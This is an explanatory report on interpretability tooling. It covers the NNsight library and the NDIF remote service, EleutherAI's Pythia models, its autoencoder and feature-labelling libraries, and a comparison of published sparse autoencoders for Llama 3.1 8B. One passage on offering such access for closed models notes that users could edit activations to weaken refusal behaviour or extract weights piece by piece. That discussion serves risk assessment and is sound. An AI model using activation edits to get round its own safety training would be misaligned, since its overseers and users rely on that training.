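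Anthropic had built an internal tool with a similar purpose, called Garçon, which lets researchers attach any code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe when users share a model, because one person's code could interfere with another's, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

### Newer versions run the code directly

NNsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. In the original design, an expression such as `step.input` produced a proxy, a stand-in for a value that did not exist yet. Each time the user applied an operation to the proxy, NNsight added that operation to the graph. But ordinary code often needs the real value. For example, a researcher might want to zero a layer only if another activation is above 5, and Python can't evaluate that condition using a proxy.

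In June 2025 NDIF (2025) announced a prerelease of NNsight 0.5 with "no more proxies". According to the project page for version 0.6.2, NDIF's *nnsight*, the library now takes the user's code out of the indented block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. The code then continues with the actual numbers, and according to NNsight's guide, ordinary "if" statements now work.

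In return, code within one block must now request layers in the order the model runs them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because layer 2 has already finished. This rule also prevents cycles, as the old one did, because a user can't send a value back to a layer that has already run. The "truth" example already follows this order, so it needs no changes.

The new design makes NNsight easier to use, but it weakens the paper's argument that sharing is safer on NDIF than on Garçon. That argument relied on NDIF receiving a graph of recorded operations instead of arbitrary code, and now the user's Python runs next to the model. The contents list of NDIF's technical guide includes a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote runs, so the server presumably restricts what the code can import. Safety would then depend on how good those restrictions are.

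### When remote access saves time

The team timed NDIF on activation patching, the method of swapping activations between runs that Huang and colleagues used to test OpenAI's neuron explanations. It ran 32 examples from an indirect object identification dataset in one batch on eight sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the other person's name, "Ann". The team compared NDIF with a dedicated machine that had four H100 chips and had to load each model first. The table gives the times in seconds, with the totals calculated from the other columns.

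| OPT parameters | Dedicated: loading | Dedicated: run | Dedicated: total | NDIF: setup | NDIF: run | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 3.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
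| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 12.25 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that NDIF saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, though by the totals in the table it is already slightly faster at 1.3 billion. All of the gain comes from not having to load the model. The run itself takes longer on NDIF at every size, because the request and the results travel over the network.

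That gain shrinks when a researcher runs many experiments in a row, since a dedicated machine loads the model only once. With the 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start, but each run takes 0.85 seconds longer. If neither system has to set up again, the dedicated machine is faster overall from the 28th run. NDIF's users may also have to wait for each other.

Anyone who has four H100s to themselves therefore has little reason to use NDIF for models of this size. Most academics don't have that hardware, and without NDIF they would have to use a smaller model. The benchmark can't measure the benefit of access to the larger one.

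The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a service in which volunteers each host some layers of a large model. They ran private copies of both on a server with one RTX A6000 graphics card, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it changed the activations on the server and returned only the final measurement. Petals can't make changes on its servers, so it had to send the activations to the user's computer and receive the altered ones back. NDIF's advantage would be smaller in experiments where the user wants to keep the activations anyway.

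### What NDIF runs, and for whom

NDIF has one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four A40s each. NDIF's home page labels the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", which presumably means they are always loaded. It labels Llama 3.1 405B and the full DeepSeek R1 "warm", so users probably have to wait while they load.

This may be because eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B (810 gigabytes) or R1 (671 gigabytes), but not both.

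Users can also ask for models that are not on the list. In September 2025, NDIF recruited testers for this feature, which it called "hot-swapping", aiming to eventually run any model from Hugging Face. It now advertises models on demand, including training checkpoints. Its examples include gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. Checkpoints are useful for studying how a model's internals develop during training, but few people would want to store dozens of copies of a large model themselves.

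The service is free, but NDIF's pages are inconsistent about who may use it. NDIF's sign-up page, *Get Started*, offers a free key and describes all the models as "open for public use". The FAQ in NDIF's *The Fabric* says the computing is for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a help page for the outside tool lmprobe, says NDIF accepts only users based in the United States. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, from 2026, also describes NDIF as a resource for US researchers. Someone outside the US should probably find a US collaborator before planning a project around NDIF. The restriction doesn't apply to NNsight, which anyone can use on their own hardware.

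People who don't write code can run experiments on NDIF's models through Workbench, a website that opened for public testing in October 2025.

NDIF reports more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, over 1,200 members in its online chat group and users at more than 100 universities and labs. *NDIF*, a Northeastern University poster for a neuroscience conference, mentions research on how language models represent concepts in different languages, how they process sentences and whether they can reason about others' beliefs. These figures show that the tools are popular but don't measure how much people use the shared computers, because the paper count includes work that used NNsight on a local machine.

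### A European copy

NDIF also publishes its server code, so anyone with suitable hardware can set up a similar service. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this in 2025, with advice from the NDIF team. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a trial, held from 12 May to 25 June, of the group's service, the European Deep Inference Fabric.

The server had eight RTX A6000 cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. It hosted GPT-2 small and two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Together, the three models used all eight cards. GPT-2 small needs only about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, but it occupied a whole card because the software could not put two models on the same one.

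Out of 29 applicants, the team chose 16 researchers from seven countries. Use grew slowly at first and reached more than 700 requests on the busiest day, near the end. The server handled most requests, but models sometimes froze, and some runs crashed when a model was split across several GPUs. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes.

The few participants who gave feedback rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and all of them wanted to keep using it. About half estimated that it had saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more. Those shares fit a group of six, so the ratings probably come from only six people.

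The participants mostly used GPT-2 small and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest one. Many researchers could run the two smaller models on a single graphics card of their own. The trial is therefore better evidence that researchers find a hosted service convenient than that they need it for models too large for their own hardware. Several asked for newer small models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3. They also wanted built-in support for training dictionaries of features on the server, which would have avoided many of the long downloads.

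Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the software on a supercomputer in Erlangen that uses AMD chips instead of Nvidia's. The model code needed few changes. Scheduling was harder, because supercomputer users each get a fixed period of time, whereas a service like NDIF has to be available whenever somebody sends a request. The server software also needed administrator rights that the supercomputer didn't allow.

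After the trial, the Ansbach server stayed open to selected users, and the team was negotiating for access to H200 GPUs at Heilbronn University. The team also hoped to host European models such as Salamander, from Barcelona, and Teuken, from Germany's Fraunhofer Society. A small university could copy NDIF's software in a few months, but matching its hardware will take much longer.

### Could closed models be next?

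NDIF can host only models whose weights it has. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation because it excludes commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They propose that the companies offer the same kind of interface themselves. Users would send experiments to the companies' servers and receive the values they saved, while the weights would stay on those servers.

The obvious worry for a company is theft, since a user who can save values from inside a model might try to extract its weights a piece at a time. Bau suggests limiting how much data users can download. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If all users together could download only 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take at least 400 days, which would give the company plenty of time to notice. Most experiments need much smaller downloads if users do their calculations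 on the server. Under such a limit, the participants in the European trial who spent half an hour downloading activations would have had to work differently.

Bau also argues that companies would gain from the arrangement, because developers would invest more in applications built on a model they could inspect and control. Some developers are reluctant to show their training data to a large AI company that might compete with them, so Bau proposes that a neutral organisation could host the service.

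A download limit does not prevent misuse, however. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use this kind of access to exploit a model's weaknesses. A user who can change any activation could weaken whatever makes the model refuse dangerous requests. This adds little risk for Llama, because anyone can already do the same on their own copy, but a company that offered such access to a leading closed model would be giving strangers a way around its safety training. Goodfire dealt with a similar problem on its hosted service, Ember, by removing harmful features from the list. That wouldn't work here, because NNsight's users can add any direction they like.

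A company could still check the altered model's output before returning it, or open the interface only to researchers it has approved. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire and three other organisations is a much narrower version of the second option, since an interface like NNsight could serve hundreds of approved researchers remotely.

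## EleutherAI's open models, autoencoders and code

Researchers who use NDIF can examine a finished model, but they usually can't see its training text because the developer has kept it private. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, publishes the training text with the model, along with training checkpoints and the training code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for such releases and gives EleutherAI's Pythia models as an example. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models are only open-weight.

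### Why weights are not enough

Anyone with a model's weights can look for a feature and test what it does. Finding out which text taught the model that feature, or when it appeared, takes more. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, set out what research on such questions requires:

- public models trained on public text;
- frequent checkpoints, with a record of exactly what the model had read by each one;
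- models of many sizes, with the same design and the same text in the same order.

They found no existing family of models that met all of these conditions. Meta's OPT family went up to 175 billion parameters, but some of its models had only two checkpoints. GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family, had at least 30, but its models were trained on slightly different data in different orders.

The conditions depend on each other. A researcher can count how often a fact appears in a public dataset, but needs the order in which the model saw the data to tell how often a half-trained model had seen that fact. To change one thing and repeat the same stretch of training, the researcher also needs the training code and the saved state of the training run.

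### The Pythia models

EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on the Pile with near-duplicates removed, making 16 models. It later added two smaller sizes, with 14 million and 31 million parameters.

Training each model took 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of 300 billion. EleutherAI saved the model before training began, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. That gives 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model. A script rebuilds every batch in its original order, so a researcher who downloads the checkpoint from step 50,000 can list the 105 billion tokens the model had been trained on by then.

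The Pythia team put consistency ahead of performance. For example, it used the same batch size for every model, although most developers use smaller batches for small models. Pythia still did about as well as OPT models of the same size on standard tests. The Apache 2.0 licence covers all the models and checkpoints.

### Rerunning the end of training

Language models tend to link occupations with a gender. Biderman and colleagues used the full record to test how far the pronouns in the training text cause this.

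The Pythia researchers took four of their models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then repeated the rest of the run on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated a longer stretch of 63 billion tokens, about a fifth of the training. They compared the retrained models with the originals, which had been trained on the same text with the pronouns unchanged.

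With Pythia, the swapped pronouns were the only deliberate difference from the original training data. A researcher could fine-tune Llama on text with swapped pronouns, but that text might differ from Llama's training data in many other ways, such as topic or style, which could explain any change in the model.

WinoBias measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. This preference fell in every case, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, were noisy but also fell, most clearly for the larger models. The team adapted both tests because neither was designed for this type of model. The models' general ability to predict text barely suffered.

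Another experiment needed the exact training order to test the team's suspicion that models memorise more of the text that appears late in training. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised sequences were spread about evenly through training, so a developer can't stop a model from memorising private text by placing it early. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting such text at the beginning, because the developer can then test for memorisation before completing the run.

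### Fifty runs with different seeds

Each original Pythia model comes from a single training run, so a surprising result could be an accident of that run. A random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, making 50 runs including the originals. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints, and the team also published the shuffled training text for each seed.

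Training was mostly stable, and models of the same size reached similar accuracy. But in two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, the training loss jumped suddenly and the final scores were lower.

Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers, however. The team compared the answers of different seeds using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

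By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on the tests the team highlights. If two models would agree on 25% of four-choice questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. A researcher who explains why one Pythia model gets a particular question wrong may be explaining an error that a model trained from another seed would not make. Autoencoders trained on the same model also differ from seed to seed.

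Scores on the gender-bias tests, including a version of CrowS-Pairs, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attributed this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. The fall in CrowS-Pairs scores in the pronoun experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the fall in WinoBias scores.

The team also looked for early signs of the two bad runs. It described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, but the bad runs departed from that order long before their test scores dropped. Such a sign would help anyone paying for a training run to stop a bad one early. However, the team could predict a run's final score reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when most of the budget has been spent.

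### Training autoencoders without storing activations

EleutherAI trains its autoencoders with sparsify, a small code library that follows OpenAI's TopK recipe. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* explains how to use it. One command starts training on the residual stream of any language model from Hugging Face:

```
python -m sparsify EleutherAI/pythia-160m
```

Adding `--transcode` to the command trains transcoders instead.

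Most other libraries, including SAELens, run the model over the training text once and save the activations to disk, which can take a lot of space. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Training a transcoder for every layer requires the input and output of each MLP, or 16 × 2 × 2,048 = 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the activations for a billion tokens take up 131 terabytes, and EleutherAI usually trains on 8 to 10 billion tokens.

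Sparsify runs the model on a batch of text, uses the activations to update the autoencoders, and discards the activations before the next batch. A user therefore needs storage only for the text, the model and the autoencoders. In one of EleutherAI's examples, a machine with eight GPUs trains autoencoders for every second layer of Llama 3 8B, using no more than 48 gigabytes of memory on each GPU.

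Because Sparsify doesn't store activations, a researcher who wants to compare three learning rates in separate runs has to run the model over the same text three times. With stored activations, they would run it once. Sparsify therefore suits people who already know which settings they want.

Training this way also makes it harder to shuffle the tokens, which developers usually do so that each batch mixes many passages. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint overview from August 2025 introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that leaving out the shuffling made transcoder training less stable but had little effect on the finished transcoders.

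### Labelling features for less

EleutherAI published code for labelling features in July 2024 and now calls it Delphi. The code follows the method OpenAI used on GPT-2 neurons but tests the labels more cheaply.

EleutherAI uses two tasks that are simpler than having a model predict the activation on every token. In detection, the model reads the explanation and a few passages and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some words marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. For a feature that activates on idioms, a correct mark might surround "over the moon", and an incorrect mark might surround other words in the sentence.

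EleutherAI's scoring tasks use about 780 prompt tokens to score five passages, compared with about 24,000 for OpenAI's method. EleutherAI calculated the following costs per million features using prices from 30 July 2024.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing explanations | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| OpenAI's simulation method | $4,700 | $96,000 |

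EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A dictionary of 131,072 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would give roughly that many. The open models' explanations were somewhat worse than Claude's, but a small group is much more likely to be able to afford $1,300 than $200,000. Someone with suitable hardware can also run Llama locally and pay no API fees.

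Detection and fuzzing are cheaper than OpenAI's simulation scoring but agree with it only partly. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. EleutherAI expected the methods to agree reasonably well, although it doesn't treat the simulation score as the truth.

EleutherAI reported that in fuzzing, the scoring model "utterly fails" to recognise passages in which the wrong words are marked, even though those words are chosen at random. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new sentences from the explanations, many explanations led to sentences that did not activate the feature. Giving the explaining model more information, or asking it to reason step by step, did not significantly improve the scores and often made the explanations vague. Using examples from the whole range of activations helped, because explanations based only on the strongest activations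 were too narrow.

Some features can't be explained from the text that activates them. One feature in a Pythia model activated on assorted function words and punctuation. The explaining model could interpret it only when given the words the feature promoted, such as "she" and "her".

For such cases, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adds a test of what a feature does to the output. The model writes one text normally and another with the feature strengthened. A second model then estimates how likely the explanation is after reading each text:

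score = average of [log p(explanation | steered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

If an explanation has a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the steered text, its score is ln(0.08 / 0.02), or about 1.39. An explanation unrelated to the feature's effect should score about 0. Scores can be compared fairly only at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering can make any feature's effect obvious. The test addresses a gap that Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's explanations of neurons.

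Many features still lack a good label. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens EleutherAI ran through it. The explaining model also receives only 32 tokens at a time, so it will probably miss features that depend on a longer passage.

### Skip transcoders

Delphi also gave EleutherAI a way to compare different kinds of dictionary. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used it to test a new design, the skip transcoder. An ordinary transcoder predicts an MLP's output using sparse features alone. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output:

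f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The first term contains the features, and W_skip x is the new skip path. For example, a made-up MLP might receive a single number x and output 2x when x is 4 or less, and 2x + 3(x − 4) when x is larger. The skip path can supply the 2x, so one feature only has to add 3(x − 4) when x is above 4. At x = 3, the feature is inactive and the output is 6. At x = 6, the skip path gives 12 and the feature adds 6, for a total of 18. Without the skip path, features would also have to reproduce the 2x on every input.

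Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs. Detection is the percentage of passages the scoring model sorted correctly. The last two columns show how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces its own activations.

| Model | Features | k | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
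|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every row. The better labels seem to come mostly from using a transcoder, with or without the skip path. On Pythia 160M with k = 32, an ordinary transcoder scored 78.7% on detection, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. Adding the skip path lowered the loss.

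Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should switch from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Their comparison is less informative about SAEs on the residual stream, where OpenAI, Qwen and Goodfire trained theirs. They expected skip transcoders to do well at tracing computations but had not tested this.

Lindsey and colleagues' overview reports that test, which Paulo and Shabalin took part in. The team measured how much of the influence on a model's output it could trace through features back to the prompt rather than lose to reconstruction errors. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones but generally did worse on this measure. The team suspects that the skip path carries errors forward from earlier layers. On a small Llama model, the skip path appeared to help somewhat, though cross-layer transcoders were better still. The team doesn't consider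 skip transcoders a clear improvement for this purpose.

### Tracing computations with Attribute

Attribution graphs are researchers' maps of these computations. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. Lin uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for which the graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lin suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, which supports this account.

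Anthropic introduced the method for making the graphs, and EleutherAI then released its own library for it, Attribute, which works with cross-layer transcoders. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program released another, Circuit Tracer. Because the two libraries are independent, a result that appears in both is less likely to come from a programming error. Lindsey and colleagues report that these and other reimplementations reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly on small models with less interesting behaviour.

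EleutherAI also published clt-training, a library for training cross-layer transcoders on a few GPUs. Like sparsify, it computes activations as it goes.

### Autoencoders with short instructions

EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection on Hugging Face includes dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 70M and 160M. Outsiders can get these autoencoders, the models and every token the models were trained on. *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list by the Hugging Face user dlouapre, includes larger dictionaries for Pythia 410M and Llama 3.2 1B.

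EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* covers layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, with one dictionary for the residual stream and one for the MLP at each layer. Its MIT licence allows almost any use, unlike Qwen-Scope's terms.

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, EleutherAI published SAE and skip transcoder releases for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Few researchers can run R1, which Goodfire studied, but this much smaller model takes up only about 3 gigabytes.

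The instructions that come with these files are often very short. EleutherAI's page for the DeepSeek SAEs has little more than two lines of loading code and gives no L0 or reconstruction error. The code imports "sae", the old name of the sparsify library, so anyone who installs the current version has to correct it. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns*, an outside paper that uses the SAEs on school maths problems, takes its description of their training from sparsify's general instructions.

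EleutherAI's *skip transcoder DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B 65k* has fuller documentation, which names the training text and reports that the transcoders leave between 1% and 37% of the variance unexplained. It doesn't identify the layers where they perform worst, which a user would want to know before relying on any of them. The transcoders also cover only the first 15 MLPs, so nobody can use them to trace a computation through to the model's answer.

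Outside hosts can't always supply missing details. Neuronpedia's page for one of the Llama 3.1 dictionaries, *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, shows "No Configuration Found" where the training settings should be.

Some releases are also unfinished. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) is a set of autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, but only the layer 24 autoencoder finished training. EleutherAI described the others as "early checkpoints" and promised to update them as training continued. In January 2025, the release page's history showed no changes after 16 July 2024. Anyone who downloads the whole set without reading the page could conclude that a layer is hard to interpret when its autoencoder is only partly trained.

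A small staff and borrowed computing probably explain much of this. Stability AI provided the computing for Pythia and PolyPythias, and CoreWeave provided it for the skip transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues developed with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The training code is also public, so others can finish or replace a poor autoencoder. That is a fair defense of EleutherAI in the case of Llama 3 8B, but each user would need time and chips to redo work that EleutherAI had offered as finished or to complete work it had promised to finish.

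### Are the models too small?

The more serious objection is that researchers who want to understand planning or deception in current models may find neither behavior in Pythia. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters and dates from 2023. The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million, because the team lacked the resources to train larger ones.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes at many training checkpoints to measure how well the models represented grammar, sentiment and other properties of text. The results changed over training in nearly the same way at every model size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes. Researchers can therefore use a smaller model in place of a larger one to study some questions, at least between 14 million and 410 million parameters.

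The larger Pythia models provide a counterexample. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer trivia and arithmetic questions better when the relevant terms appear more often in the training text. This link emerged about 45% of the way through training, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The PolyPythias models are all smaller than that, so a study of them alone would have missed it.

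Other groups have since applied the same principle to newer models. Alongside Pythia, Lambert lists Ai2's Olmo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Marin. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced another week of fully open releases. Such openness remains rare among the best-known open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none provided the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

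### Releases since 2025

EleutherAI worked most actively on interpretability artifacts between mid-2024 and August 2025. It released the DeepSeek dictionaries in January 2025, PolyPythias in March, and Attribute and clt-training by August. In June it also released Common Pile v0.1, a dataset of openly licensed text.

The latest items on EleutherAI's news list date from June 2025 to May 2026, and none is about autoencoders. The only one from 2026 looks back on a summer research programme. EleutherAI has not announced there that it is retiring any tools, so users have to judge from the state of each tool whether it has been retired. The instructions for sparsify 1.3.0 still list stored activations as a planned feature.

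PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists six EleutherAI packages. Besides sparsify and Delphi, they include Bergson, which traces what a model has learned back to its training examples. Researchers can make full use of Bergson only with models whose training text they can get, such as Pythia and Olmo.

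## Can outsiders reproduce and compare published autoencoders?

Goodfire, EleutherAI and OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, have each published autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so outsiders can compare them more directly than most releases. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes the OpenMOSS collection. At each of the model's 32 layers, OpenMOSS trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and also trained a transcoder. It made a narrow and a wide version of each, 256 dictionaries in all.

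Reproducing an autoencoder can mean running the published file, training a new autoencoder from the published materials, or finding the same features in the new one. Outsiders who can run the file may not be able to train a new autoencoder, and one they do train may not learn the same features.

### Three releases for Llama 3.1 8B

| | Goodfire | EleutherAI | *Llama Scope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Instruct (chat) | Base | Base |
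| Layers | 19 | 23 and 29 | All 32 |
| Width | 65,536 | 262,144 | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| L0 | 91 | Adjustable | 50 |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Sample of RedPajama v2 | SlimPajama |
| Amount of text | From 1 million conversations | About 8.5 billion tokens | From a collection of 627 billion tokens |
| Removed features | "Toxic" features | None reported | None reported |
| Training code | Not published | Published | Published |
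| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | MIT | Apache 2.0 |

The EleutherAI column describes the group's wider set of autoencoders, which has twice as many features as an earlier set it released. The SlimPajama figure is the size of the whole dataset, but OpenMOSS used only part of it. Goodfire states on its download page that it filtered both the 8B and 70B files.

### What the differences do to the features

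Goodfire trained its autoencoder on the chat version of Llama, using conversations, so it should be the best of the three for studying how an assistant treats its user. The OpenMOSS team also tested its base-model autoencoders on the chat version and found that they transferred. But an autoencoder trained on the base model can't have learned a direction that only appeared during chat training, and good average reconstruction could hide a few missing features of that kind.

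The other two releases use web text that covers more subjects. Llama Scope's dataset, SlimPajama, also includes code, books and academic papers, while RedPajama v2 contains only web pages, so a researcher looking for programming features would probably do better with Llama Scope.

Even the choice of examples from a single body of text affects the resulting autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The random samples gave better reconstruction, but the varied samples gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of the comparisons.

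Only Llama Scope lets a user follow a concept through the whole model. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which uses the Goodfire autoencoder, describes the usual view that early layers mostly represent surface patterns in the text, middle-to-late layers represent abstract meaning and behaviour, and the last layers prepare the next token. On that view, Goodfire's layer 19 is a sensible choice for studying behaviour, and EleutherAI's layer 29 is close to the model's output.

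Width affects how finely a dictionary divides concepts. OpenMOSS found features in its wide dictionaries that the narrow ones lacked, including one about Brexit. In a wide dictionary, a general feature can also fail to activate on words that a more specific feature already covers. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. A user who tested the general feature on that word would wrongly conclude that its label was mistaken.

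Width and L0 together determine how often the average feature is active. Goodfire's autoencoder uses 91 of its 65,536 features on an average token, so the average feature is active once every 720 tokens. The wide Llama Scope dictionaries use 50 of 131,072, so their average feature is active once every 2,600 tokens or so, and a user needs more than three times as much text to collect the same number of examples.

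EleutherAI trained its autoencoders with MultiTopK, a loss from OpenAI's paper that measures reconstruction at more than one value of k. Researchers can therefore adjust L0, the number of active features per token, keeping a few for interpretation or more for accurate reconstruction.

If Goodfire's figure of 30% removed applies to the 8B download, about 19,700 of the 65,536 entries are missing, including dead ones.

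These differences make the releases hard to compare feature by feature. Goodfire and Llama Scope both cover the residual stream at layer 19, and their directions are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so anyone can compute how similar they are. But if a Goodfire feature has no counterpart in Llama Scope, the cause could be the model version, the text, the width, the training loss or chance. EleutherAI and Llama Scope are easier to compare because both used the base model and a form of TopK, and both cover layers 23 and 29. Goodfire and EleutherAI have no layer in common.

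### Running the files

For all three releases, the model and any one autoencoder fit together on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, Goodfire's autoencoder about 1.1, and each of EleutherAI's about 4.3. All 256 Llama Scope autoencoders would take up about 344 gigabytes, but few people need more than a handful at once.

Outsiders have used published autoencoders for research. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy* applies Goodfire's file to sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses Llama Scope features. Neuronpedia's page for the base model, *Llama3.1-8B*, lists both the EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS releases, so people can view their features without downloading anything.

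Users still have to check what they have loaded. OpenMOSS trained the Llama Scope dictionaries with TopK, but Neuronpedia lists the architecture of one as JumpReLU, which uses thresholds instead of a fixed k. The team apparently converted the dictionaries after training, so a user who expects exactly 50 active features may think something has gone wrong.

The feature labels are less useful. Goodfire's page directs readers to Ember for the labels of the 8B model's features, but Ember has closed. Llama Scope's labels are public but not always informative. For example, Neuronpedia labels one layer 19 feature "specific names or references related to arts and entertainment". GPT-4o mini wrote that label, and Neuronpedia gives no score for it. Neuronpedia's example passages are 128 tokens long, while OpenMOSS trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, so a feature that depends on something much earlier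 in a text may look meaningless.

Published autoencoders are also easy to miss. The sycophancy study chose layer 19 because its authors believed that no other layer of the chat model had a public autoencoder. Four months earlier, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, had used one for layer 27 of the same model. That autoencoder, by a researcher named Arditi, has 131,072 features.

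### Training them again

Llama Scope comes closest to passing the second test. OpenMOSS published its training recipe and code, the training text is public, and a single A100 chip is enough to train one dictionary. Retraining all 256 would be expensive, but an outsider can check one without retraining the others.

EleutherAI's autoencoders are nearly reproducible. Anyone can get the RedPajama sample and the code, and EleutherAI names the loss. But its page omits the learning rate, batch size and random seed, so an outsider would have to assume that the group used the default settings of the library version it had at the time. A retrained autoencoder would probably be similar in quality, but any difference would be hard to explain.

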